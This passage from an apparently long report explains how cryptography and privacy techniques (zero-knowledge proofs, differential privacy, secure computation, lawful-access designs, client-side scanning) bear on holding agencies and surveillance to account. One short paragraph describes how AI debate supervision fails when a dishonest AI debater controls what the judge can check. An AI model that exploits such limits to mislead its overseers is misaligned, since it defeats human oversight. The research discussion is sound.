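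Another difficulty is that somebody must translate the law into mathematics before anyone can prove that an agency obeyed it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes one way to do this, in which a true statement has the value zero and a false one has a value above zero. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is zero only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is.

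Suppose a law requires the agency either to approve a claim or to have an officer review the refusal. Let a be 1 if the agency approved the claim and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if an officer signed the refusal and 0 if not. The requirement then becomes (a − 1)² × (s − 1)² = 0. If the agency refused the claim and no officer signed, the left side equals 1, so no valid proof is possible. If the agency approved the claim or an officer signed the refusal, it equals 0.

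The law required a review, but the formula checks only for a signature, so an officer who signed 400 refusals in an hour without opening a file would satisfy it. A programmer could add a minimum time per file, but officers could meet it by leaving each file open without reading it. Words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" are even harder to formalize, because courts work out what they mean case by case. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate shows the formal specification was met but not that it was the right specification.

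Hicks objects more broadly to this kind of assurance because laws change and courts can reinterpret them, while code leaves little room for reinterpretation once it is running. He argues that the people affected must therefore be able to contest the rules that code enforces, and he prefers tools that give them evidence over tools that only assure them of compliance. A valid proof does not help a claimant argue that the rule is wrong. It may even count against her, since a tribunal could be impressed by the mathematics and forget how little the proof establishes.

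This is a fair criticism of proofs on their own, but less so of the full scheme in *Accountable Algorithms*, where a court can open the commitments and read the rule. Unlike ordinary disclosure, the scheme also gives the court good evidence that the rule it is reading is the one the agency used at the time. How much this helps claimants depends on how readily courts order agencies to open their files. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract for a talk on the same scheme, likewise says that technology can help achieve fairness only if suitable organisational practices support it.

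### When the rule needs a doctor's judgement

Everything so far assumes that a computer can apply the rule by itself, but many public decisions also need human judgement. Suppose a claimant gets a disability benefit if a doctor who has read her medical file judges that she cannot work. An AI system drafts the decision. The agency wants to convince an ombudsman that the file supports the decision, but without showing him the file.

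Chiesa and colleagues treat the doctor as an "oracle", which in computer science means a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can put into the calculation. A laboratory experiment can also be an oracle. They prove that no general method can check every calculation that depends on an oracle while keeping the underlying data secret, even if the checker has far more time than the calculation needs.

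The proof uses a table in which each cell contains a random digit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. A small version has 20 columns and 1,048,576 rows, one labeled with each possible string of 20 zeros and ones. Anyone may look up a cell, but only by naming its row and column. The prover claims that some row consists entirely of zeros, and the label of that row is the secret.

Each row has one chance in 1,048,576 of being all zeros, so the table has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such row. A computer could search a table this size, but with 200 columns nobody could find the row without being told where it was.

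Chiesa and colleagues compare the table to the search for a new drug. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. A company wants to show it has a molecule that passes every test, but nobody can order a test without submitting the molecule.

Suppose the table has no all-zero row. A cheat can pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would. The checker can consult the real table, but unless she looks in the cheat's row, she sees nothing to distinguish him from an honest prover with a genuine all-zero row, so she must accept the claim. To look in that row, she needs its label. Since she cannot tell in advance whether the prover is cheating, any method that catches cheats must also lead her to the label when the prover is honest, which reveals the secret.

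The result holds even for a weak form of privacy, which lets the checker learn part of the secret but not recover all of it or find another row that would work in its place.

A second AI system doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers have proposed supervising AI through debate, in which one system defends a claim and another attacks it before a judge. The method works if at least one of them is honest. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, the attacker and the judge are in the same position as the checker with her table, and can expose a false claim only by looking in the right row.

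The theorem rules out a method that works for every such calculation, but some particular questions may still have a private check. The proof also assumes that the oracle's answers are random, whereas doctors' answers follow patterns. The theorem doesn't affect ordinary computations, so the agency can still prove that it calculated a fraud score correctly. Chiesa and colleagues' paper is dated 2 October 2026, so other cryptographers have had little time to check it.

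### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a remedy. The doctor digitally signs each answer together with its question, so nobody has to ask her again to confirm that the answer is hers.

Because the questions contain the medical facts, the agency keeps the signed answers to itself and computes a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a set of answers with valid signatures which, together with the file, support the decision. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the theorem no longer rules out the proof. The ombudsman can verify the proof quickly without seeing the file or the questions. Apart from the signatures, the method needs only the standard assumption that nobody can find two inputs that a hash function maps to the same code.

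However, everyone has to trust the signer, in this case the doctor. She sees the medical facts in the questions, and she must sign only her real judgements and keep her key safe. If she signs a lie, the proof will still be valid.

An agency could also exploit disagreement among honest doctors. Chiesa and colleagues model the oracle as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, but ten doctors who read the same file may disagree. The agency could consult all ten and report only the opinion of one who thinks the claimant can work. This is like repeating a random draw until it produces the name the agency wants, and a similar remedy should work. The seed that the agency fixed with the claimant could determine which doctor reads her file, so that the agency cannot choose.

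Salfeld-Nebgen adds two precautions against the reuse of old opinions. Each request for a decision gets its own random identifier, which every signature must include, and each signature expires after a set time. Neither precaution helps if the doctor depends on the agency for her income and knows which answers it likes. The signer should therefore be someone the agency can't easily replace. Her public key also shows who she is, so a tribunal can summon her to explain her judgement, and her professional body can discipline her if she signed without reading the file.

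## Does protecting personal data make unfair treatment harder to detect?

An agency can prove that it applied one rule to everybody and still flag one group far more often than another. Detecting this requires counting flags by group, and some PETs make those counts less precise or remove the data behind them. How much evidence is lost depends mainly on the group's size and who does the counting.

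### How noise hides a small group

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. A randomised publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding a woman's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Whatever else a reader knows about her, the result tells him very little about whether she is in the database. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148.

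The standard way to satisfy the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise x with probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|). This curve is symmetric and peaks at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, and shifting the curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, regardless of how many people are in the group.

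Suppose the benefits agency flags 5% of claimants overall but 20 of the 40 in one group, where equal treatment would mean about two flags. The agency then publishes the group's count. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people, or 35 percentage points of the group's flag rate, so the published count could easily be 6 or 34. In a group of 4,000, the same noise amounts to only 0.35 points, so a flag rate of 50% would be obvious.

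Noise also creates false alarms. The chance that it adds 18 or more to a count is ½ × e^(−1.8), or about 8%. If the agency divided its 100,000 claimants into 2,500 groups of 40 and flagged two people in each, about 200 groups would appear to have 20 or more flags. A journalist could not tell a group that the agency really had mistreated from those 200. At this setting, small groups lose most of the statistical evidence they would need to support a complaint.

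A larger ε restores much of it but gives each claimant a weaker privacy guarantee. At ε = 1 the standard deviation falls to 1.4 people, or 3.5 points, about as much as the count would vary anyway if the agency flagged 5% of people at random. Noise of that size would almost never turn two flags into 20.

An agency's choice of tables can also hide unfair treatment of a large group. A campaigner who adds up 100 noisy counts for groups of 40 gets a total for 4,000 people with an error of about 3.5 points, ten times the error if the agency had added noise once to the total. The agency can therefore hide unfairness that follows language or family type if it publishes only by street.

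A confidential audit avoids the problem. The noise is meant to protect people's data from the public, so the auditor can work with exact counts. She could report that the agency flagged one group at ten times the average rate without releasing the table. But the group's members would have to trust her, and they would have no figures to challenge her with if she decided that nothing was wrong.

### The 2020 census

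The US government has applied this mathematics to census data. Census counts determine each state's seats in Congress, and courts use the detailed figures on race to help decide whether a voting map discriminates against minorities.

The Census Bureau had long altered its tables to protect people. One method, "swapping", exchanges the records of similar households in different places, so that a reader can't be sure an unusual family lives where the table shows. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that the Bureau extended swapping to the redistricting data for the 2000 census and enhanced the method for 2010. In 2017 the Bureau decided its older methods would not withstand known attacks. An attacker can treat thousands of published tables as equations, solve them to reconstruct individual records, and match the records to names in commercial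 databases. According to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021), a page from a US privacy group, the Bureau showed that such attacks could identify tens of millions of people.

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. The software adds noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the city block. It then adjusts them so that none is negative and the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. Some figures, including the state populations that determine seats in Congress, receive no noise, and the Bureau leaves them out of its privacy accounting. The noise follows a bell-shaped distribution rather than a Laplace distribution, and the accounting uses a related definition of privacy.

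A policy committee set the privacy budget, the total ε for the whole release. In June 2021 it chose 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, well above the values in early tests that had alarmed users. Under the simple definition given earlier, an ε of 17.14 would allow a factor of about 28 million, which leaves little of the strong worst-case guarantee that makes differential privacy attractive. However, the Bureau spread the budget over many tables and levels of geography, so each count used only a small share of it, and a real attacker would probably learn far less than the worst case allows.

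Researchers disagreed about the damage to the figures. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) studied test data that the Bureau released before settling on the final budget, and found that the method tended to undercount racially mixed voting precincts. But *Census TopDown* (2022), which used reconstructed data from Texas, concluded that mapmakers could still balance the populations of districts and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) found that the raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but that the data were about as accurate as swapped data after the Bureau's adjustments. The remaining errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

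If the two methods are about equally accurate, the best argument for the new one is that outsiders can examine it. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) includes Bureau slides that list the code, technical documents and trial data it released. With swapping, the Bureau kept secret the share of households it swapped, because an attacker who knew the details could undo some of the protection. A small minority therefore had no way to work out how wrong its own count might be. Differential privacy still protects people when an attacker knows the method and the budget, so the Bureau could publish both. The later adjustments make the final error harder to calculate than in the benefits example, but researchers could at least study it.

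Being open about the noise also gave opponents something specific to object to. Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that the noise would damage the data it needed to redraw its districts. EPIC reported that a federal court rejected the challenge. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the state eventually dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures.

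### The ban on noise

The dispute started again in September 2025, when America First Legal, a group co-founded by a senior adviser to President Trump, backed a lawsuit in Florida. The suit sought to keep the Bureau's privacy method out of the 2030 census and to have the 2020 figures revised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). In February 2026 the court ruled that the plaintiffs had sued too late. They filed a new version challenging a different statistical technique, which the judges dismissed in July, according to Democracy Docket's *Florida Census Statistical Method Challenge*.

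By then the government had banned the noise without a court order. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued an order that said noise "shall not be used for any statistical product", as quoted in the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026). The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing figures for broader categories or larger areas. It may withhold figures only as a last resort.

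Both permitted methods can hide a small group more thoroughly than noise does. The table shows the results of four methods for the 40 claimants. In the hypothetical case used for coarsening, the agency merges them into a district of 4,000 and flags 5% of everyone else there.

| Method | What the public sees | What the public cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at ε = 1 | A count close to 20, with a known margin of error | Whether the agency flagged a particular person |
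| Swapping | A count that includes some other people's records | How wrong the count is, if the swapping rate is secret |
| Coarsening | 218 flags among 4,000 people, or 5.45% | That the agency treated 40 of them differently |
| Suppression | No figure | Anything about the group |

Coarsening can also fail to protect people. If the agency publishes a total for the 4,000 in one table and a total for 3,960 of them in another, anyone can subtract to get the exact figure for the remaining 40. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown to be insufficient.

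North Carolina's state budget office says the order gave no reason for the change (NC OSBM, 2026). Bureau officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain. That is a fair concern, since few voters could say what an ε of 17.14 means. But the public could examine and criticise the old policy before it took effect. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told MTPR that the new order took both the public and the experts out of the process.

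Plans for the 2030 census are now unsettled. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects that the Bureau will have to completely redesign its redistricting data, and he thinks most mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable. Jarosz warns that the Bureau may be unable to publish anything for counties with only a couple of hundred people. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau is already preparing for the census. Its main annual survey has been disrupted too. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that one set of results came out six weeks late and that the next had no release date.

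A second proposal could make discrimination harder to detect than either noise or coarsening does. In September 2026 the administration proposed that the census stop producing data on race and ethnicity, according to WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026). Researchers can allow for noise in a count, but under this proposal they would have no new census counts by race or ethnicity to work with.

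### When nobody recorded the group

Many agencies already lack data on protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. An agency that never records ethnicity can't lose it to a hacker or feed it into a fraud model. This is a real benefit, given that the Dutch tax authority's childcare model used whether a claimant had Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But a model without ethnicity data can still discriminate through postcodes or types of income, and an auditor then can't count how many people it flagged in each ethnic group.

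Researchers can try to infer personal data that an agency does not collect. The US tax service does not ask taxpayers their race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated it from names and addresses. The paper found that the service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, mainly because of how it selected people to audit among those claiming a tax credit for low earners. Such estimates rely on census figures for the racial makeup of surnames and neighbourhoods. If the census stops counting race, researchers looking for similar disparities will have to use increasingly outdated figures.

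Guessing people's ethnicity also distorts the result. Suppose the benefits agency flags 10% of one group and 5% of another of the same size, and the auditor assigns a fifth of each group to the other by mistake. She would measure rates of 9% and 6%, a gap of three points instead of five. If she makes more mistakes about people the agency flagged, the measured gap could be either too small or too large. Inferring people's ethnicity without asking them is also intrusive.

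Michael Veale, a technology-law scholar at University College London, points out that the usual techniques for removing bias from a model assume access to sensitive data, an assumption that stricter privacy law makes unrealistic. He and Reuben Binns suggested three alternatives in *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017). A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and test for bias. Organisations could share what they have learned about how bias arises in similar systems. Analysts could also search the data for unusual patterns to investigate. The last two can help an auditor decide where to look, but only the first would let her measure the difference in treatment between two ethnic groups.

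### The Boston wage-gap studies

A project in Boston showed that secure multi-party computation can do much of a trusted third party's work without anybody holding all the data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure how much less women earned than men, but employers would not hand over their payrolls. Boston University wrote software that did not require them to, and piloted it in June 2015.

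The method resembles the one that let three organisations average their spending, but only two parties add the numbers. Each employer masks its pay totals with random numbers, then sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers, encrypted, to the council. The difference between the two parties' sums is the true total for all the employers. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* explains that the method never reveals to the server what any one company pays.

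Employers accepted this arrangement. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* says the 2016 report covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees with $11 billion in annual earnings. The 2017 report covered 114 companies and 166,000 employees, and the 2021 report 134 companies and 156,000 employees with $17.4 billion in earnings.

In the first study, women earned 23 cents less than men for every dollar men earned. The gap was 30 cents in 2021, 21 cents in 2023 and 12 cents in 2025. Over the same four years, the gap between white employees and people of colour grew from 24 cents in 2021 to 27 cents in 2023 and 31 cents in 2025. *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston* (2025) attributes the latest narrowing of the gender gap partly to a fall in men's pay, while women's pay stayed about the same, and partly to women moving into senior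 executive jobs.

These trends call for some caution because the participating employers changed from study to study, and companies with bad records may have stayed away or entered false figures. A woman who suspects that her company underpays her gets no evidence from the study, since the method is designed to hide individual companies. Even so, the study measured a steadily growing racial gap that nobody could have measured from the companies' published accounts. Massachusetts has since made participation less voluntary by using the same technology for pay reports that state law requires, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*.

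A government could use the method when an agency lacks an attribute needed to compare groups. If a statistics office knows people's ethnicity and the benefits agency knows whom it flagged, the two could compute flag rates for each ethnic group without the agency learning anybody's ethnicity. They would need a reliable way to match people across the two files, and would still have to add noise to the rates for small groups, or merge those groups, before publishing.

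### When people cannot see their own data

Group statistics can show that an agency treats some people worse, but an individual who wants to challenge a decision usually needs her own file. Veale, Binns and Ausloos, in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018), show how privacy engineering can stop her from getting it. They distinguish two kinds of privacy: confidentiality, which keeps data away from others, and control, which includes the rights to see one's data, have them erased and object to their use. Most privacy-enhancing technologies provide only confidentiality.

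Their clearest case is from London. In late 2016 Transport for London recorded more than 500 million signals from passengers' phones at 54 Underground stations to study how people moved around. It replaced each phone's hardware address with a hash, after adding a secret string of characters so that nobody could hash every possible address and look for matches. It destroyed the string on the day the collection ended. Passengers had a legal right to ask for their data, but the agency said it could not comply because it could no longer tell which records belonged to which phone.

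The agency also refused to release the dataset under freedom-of-information law, because somebody might identify passengers by matching it with other data. The fear was reasonable, since four known times and places are enough to single out most people in such a dataset. The two refusals are consistent, because an attacker can tolerate wrong guesses, while an agency that sent a passenger somebody else's movements would probably break the law. But together they left the passenger at risk of exposure with no way to manage that risk.

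In the second case, Apple refused one author's request for his recordings from Siri, its voice assistant. Apple said it stored recordings under a random device identifier and had not built a tool to search for them. Google, which ran a similar service, let its users search and manage their recordings. Veale and colleagues were unconvinced by Apple's reasons because databases normally come with a search function and Apple stored details such as users' contacts alongside the identifier. They argue that the effect on people's rights is the same whether or not an organisation uses privacy as a deliberate tactic, and they do not accuse the organisation in either case of doing so.

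Veale's *Denied by Design* (2025) extends the concern from personal files to whole systems. Large platforms have begun to encrypt both users' messages and the workings of the algorithms that recommend content and allocate opportunities. Veale suggests that some want to protect privacy, while others hope to avoid liability by not seeing what their systems do. Developers can then struggle to find out how a system behaves, and outside researchers with a legal right to data may find that the company has none to share. Enforce's *The 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) similarly urges designers to judge PETs by a broad idea of privacy based on human rights, not by confidentiality alone.

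A benefits agency could end up in the same position while trying to protect claimants' privacy. Suppose a secure enclave scores each claim, passes only the word "flag" to a caseworker and erases everything else. Hackers could steal very little, but if the software misread a claimant's income, neither she nor the agency could find out.

Developers of these tools reply that encryption need not prevent scrutiny. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) recommends published code and reproducible builds, as in the enclave audits, though it acknowledges that openness doesn't guarantee security. Published code would show the claimant how the agency treats claims in general, but not which income figure it used for hers. OpenMined's *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access* proposes structured transparency, in which outside researchers receive answers instead of data. A researcher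 could measure flag rates this way if the system records enough to compute them, but the claimant still wouldn't get her file.

Veale and colleagues propose remedies that deal with her problem more directly. They want organisations to build parallel systems for answering people's requests, and to state openly in their legally required data-protection impact assessments which rights a design weakens. Transport for London, for instance, could have left its secret string with an independent body for six months, so that passengers who proved they owned a phone could get that phone's records. Hackers might have stolen the string during that time, a risk the agency avoided by destroying it.

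The benefits agency has an easier task, because it must know who its claimants are to pay them. It can encrypt each file, including the inputs to the fraud score, and send the claimant a key with her decision letter. She could then read her file even if most of the agency's staff could not. The agency would have to keep a second key somewhere safe, since many claimants would lose theirs before they decided to appeal.

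## Can secret surveillance be held to account without exposing its targets?

The police have to start reading a suspect's email in secret, because if he knew, he would destroy the evidence or switch to another account. They therefore can't send him the key to his own file, as a benefits agency can for a claimant. But if the surveillance stays secret forever, neither the suspect nor the public can find out whether the police had permission or kept to its terms.

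In the United States, investigators who want someone's email usually ask a judge to order the email company to hand it over. The judge often seals the order, which hides it from the public for a time, and forbids the company from telling its customer. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) relays the complaints of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests. Courts forget to unseal old orders. Suspects can't appeal orders they don't know about, and companies save money by cooperating. When a judge refuses an order, the agency often doesn't appeal, for fear of a precedent that would restrict it in other cases. Higher courts therefore give judges almost no guidance.

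The public also can't tell how much surveillance there is. Google reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts, but it published those figures voluntarily. That year, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Smith proposed that courts publish a cover sheet for each sealed order, with details such as the suspected crime and the date the seal expires. Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version that can prove more while revealing less about each case.

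### Sealed orders on a public ledger

The design uses a ledger, a public list to which participants can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. A request for a suspect's email would go like this:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, with at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order. It sends the request itself privately to the company.
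3. The company checks the judge's signature and the ledger. It then hands over the data and posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that the order covered it.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the original commitment.

The Brooklyn prosecutor would have found it harder to use a forged order under this system, because the order would have had no matching entry from a judge. The courts could also use the date on each entry as a reminder to unseal the order.

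Even an unreadable entry can reveal information. If a judge in a quiet rural district posts one, a local gang may guess that it is the target. To reduce this risk, the agency can prove that its request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders nationwide without showing which one, and the judge can sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts.

For statistics, each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders she issued against Google, into twelve random shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeal courts. The appeal courts compute the national total together, and no judge's own figure comes out as long as at least one of the twelve stays honest. They can also count how many judges issued more than ten such orders, which current reports don't reveal. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype for a judiciary of about 900 judges:

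| Task | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| National total, with every judge's computer taking an equal part | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| National total through twelve appeal courts | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Number of judges above a threshold, through twelve appeal courts | Nearly 250 judges | Tens of minutes |
| Proving that a request matches an order | One request | A few seconds to about two minutes |
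| Checking that proof against one order | One proof | A few thousandths of a second |
| Checking it against 1,000 possible orders | One proof | About a third of a second |

The tests ran all the participants on a single computer with made-up figures, and the appeal-court times exclude the time needed to send shares, so the system would be slower in real courts. But courts publish such statistics only once or twice a year, and getting an order often takes hours or days, so speed is not the obstacle.

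The prototype's proofs cover less than the full design. They can show that the email address in a request is the one the judge approved, but not that she had good reason to approve it. The prototype also doesn't implement a proof that the company sent only the permitted data.

An agency and a company can also bypass the ledger by colluding. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to catch this by asking for the ledger entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. This is a reasonable check on the police but a poor one on intelligence agencies, whose data may never reach a trial.

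### When the law is secret too

Intelligence agencies sometimes work under rules that the public can't read. Goitein (2016) pointed out that secret official legal analyses had authorised the CIA's torture of detainees and the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping of Americans' international communications. Both programmes are now widely considered illegal.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) tries to make even secret rules auditable. In outline, the authority that makes a secret rule commits to it cryptographically, and the agency does the same for each of its records. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the records obey the rule, which outsiders can check without seeing the rule or the records. Nobody can backdate a record, and an agency that has to delete data can do so accountably. In one variant, the agency pays a fine that depends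 on the contents of a record, without revealing them.

Like any proof of rule-following, this one would not have stopped the wiretapping, because the wiretapping complied with the secret legal analysis. The scheme does show whether an agency departed from its instructions, and it preserves those instructions for a later inquiry. If Australian officials had committed to their legal advice on Robodebt at the time, Holmes would have found it easier to establish what they knew and when.

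Other cryptographers reject the premise that the rules may be secret. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) sets out principles for lawful surveillance, and *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) restates them. Under these principles, any procedure that handles the private data of people not under suspicion must be public and unclassified. A secret procedure may use only public information and the data of people named or described in a warrant. Details of a case can stay hidden, but citizens must be able to read the procedure and vote to change it. This is the better starting point for a democracy, since voters can't object to a rule they have never seen.

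### Searching for someone without a name

The police often don't know whom they are looking for. In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI obtained lists of the phones that had been near three banks when they were robbed. The lists covered about 150,000 users, and only one phone had been near all three robberies. Its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The FBI also had the numbers of everyone else on the lists, and the public doesn't know what it did with those numbers.

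Segal and colleagues showed how to find the one phone without reading the other numbers. Their method uses encryption that gives the same result whatever order the agencies apply it in. In a toy example, the phone number is 5, and each agency encrypts a number by raising it to a secret power, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The first agency's power is 3 and the second's is 7. If the first agency goes first, 5 becomes 10 and then 14. If the second goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. The phone ends up as 14 in either order, so the agencies can spot a match without knowing whose number it is. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

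The full protocol has four steps:

1. A repository holds the phone records under a layer of encryption from each participating agency. This first kind of encryption is randomised, so the same number looks different every time and nobody can compare entries.
2. Each agency in turn removes its randomised layer and adds a layer of the second kind, using a temporary key.
3. The agencies compare the results and find the codes that appear on every list.
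4. If there are suspiciously many matches, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read them. Otherwise the agencies decrypt the matches and nothing else.

The first version took 116.2 minutes on 150,000 records spread over three computers. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes, on faster machines that processed many records at once. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* describes a version in which an agency, a judge and a legislative oversight body must all take part to unlock anything. The judge can also set how many lists a phone must appear on.

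The 2016 paper extends the method to a suspect's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. If each person phones 30 others, three steps reach about 27,000 people. A single call to a popular pizza restaurant can connect a suspect with everyone else who ordered there. The software gathers such a group in encrypted form in under two minutes, and the agencies can then look for people who also appear on another list.

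This protects bystanders well as long as at least one agency refuses to join in an abuse. If all of them cooperate, they can decrypt the whole repository. The method also doesn't check whether the places on the lists have anything to do with a crime. An official who replaced three robberies with three protest marches would get a list of the most committed protesters. A judge has to catch that, so somebody outside the police must be able to read the request.

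### Opening encrypted messages

Phone companies can read their own records of who called whom, but not messages sent with end-to-end encryption, for which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The police argue that a judge's warrant should let them read a suspect's messages, as it lets them search a suspect's house, and that some crimes will otherwise go unsolved.

The usual proposal is to give the authorities a master key. Most security researchers oppose this, because a thief or a dishonest official could use the key without leaving a trace. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer asked whether cryptography could at least make misuse visible. Kaptchuk lists the minimum conditions in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*. The police need a warrant that fits limits society has agreed on, and they must leave a public trace before they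 can read anything. The mathematics has to enforce these conditions, because a law won't deter the people most likely to abuse the system.

In the simpler of their two designs, a judge approves a warrant and the police activate it by posting an entry on a public ledger. The entry includes a proof that the warrant is within the limits, along with whatever the agreed rules require the police to disclose, such as the type of crime. Every messaging app reads the latest entry and encrypts two copies of each message, one for the recipient and one for the police. The police can open their copy only if the warrant covers that message, and the sender can't tell whether it does.

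This works only for messages sent after the warrant. Investigators often want older ones, for instance after a terrorist attack. To make those accessible, the sender's app would have to encrypt each message so that a future ledger entry could unlock it, before anyone knows who will be a suspect. Green and colleagues show that any such system needs a form of extractable witness encryption, a very powerful tool. Cryptographers doubt that a general version of it can exist. Green and colleagues suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

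Other researchers have tried to make abuse more difficult. Green and colleagues cite one scheme in which, for each message, the police must solve a mathematical puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, and another in which they must get help from randomly chosen custodians. Both would restore some of the effort that automated reading removes. Green and colleagues expect the police to reject arbitrary obstacles that slow down legitimate cases, and they say their own designs are not for real-world use either. Criminals could also encrypt their messages with separate software before sending them.

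### Scanning on the phone

Another approach keeps the encryption but searches each message on the sender's phone before encrypting it. The strongest argument for this is that it could detect images of child sexual abuse. Companies find many of these images by scanning what people upload, which doesn't work if encryption prevents them from reading the files. In 2021 Apple announced a system to compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a list of known abuse images. It used encrypted set intersection so that Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

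*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers, including Schneier, sets out the main objection. A scanner searches everybody's phone without a warrant, whereas a wiretap affects a suspect. Users can't inspect the list of images it searches for, since publishing it would help offenders, so they can't tell whether a government has added political images. Offenders can alter a picture slightly to avoid a match, and a malicious sender can craft an innocent-looking picture that triggers one. Scanners that look for new material make more mistakes than those that look for known images. If people sent a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a million, it would report 1,000 innocent pictures daily.

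A cryptographic commitment to the list could reassure users that everyone's phone checks for the same images, but it would not reveal what those images are. Independent child-protection bodies could inspect the list, though a government that controlled those bodies could still add to it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to detect child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted services. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encryption. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a position that would leave out compulsory scanning and make permanent a temporary exemption that lets companies scan voluntarily. The Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a final text in 2026. Critics still worried that voluntary scanning could become an expectation that companies would find hard to refuse.

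Britain's dispute with Apple shows that even the existence of a surveillance order can be secret. Early in 2025 the press reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users abroad. The law forbids a company to reveal such an order, and the government would neither confirm nor deny it. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand. By October the press was reporting a new order, limited to British users.

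That order concerned a security feature offered to millions of people, so publishing it would not have tipped off a suspect, and no particular investigation justified keeping it secret. Under the openness principle of Segal and colleagues, it should have been public from the start.

### When software chooses the targets

The ledger in Frankle and colleagues' design starts recording when an agency asks for an order. If an AI system picks the suspects, most of the searching has already happened by then. Suppose a model scans the phone and travel records of 10 million people and flags 2,000, and officers review those and obtain orders against 200. The ledger would show 200 orders with valid proofs, but not the search of 10 million people's records that led to them.

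Even before language models, a single order could lead to a search of many people's data. According to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, when police asked Google who had been near a crime scene, it searched roughly 592 million accounts to answer one warrant. Google no longer holds the data in a form that allows this, and police have gone back to using lists from phone masts. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* reports that investigators usually start with a pool of devices, narrow it down, and only then obtain the names.

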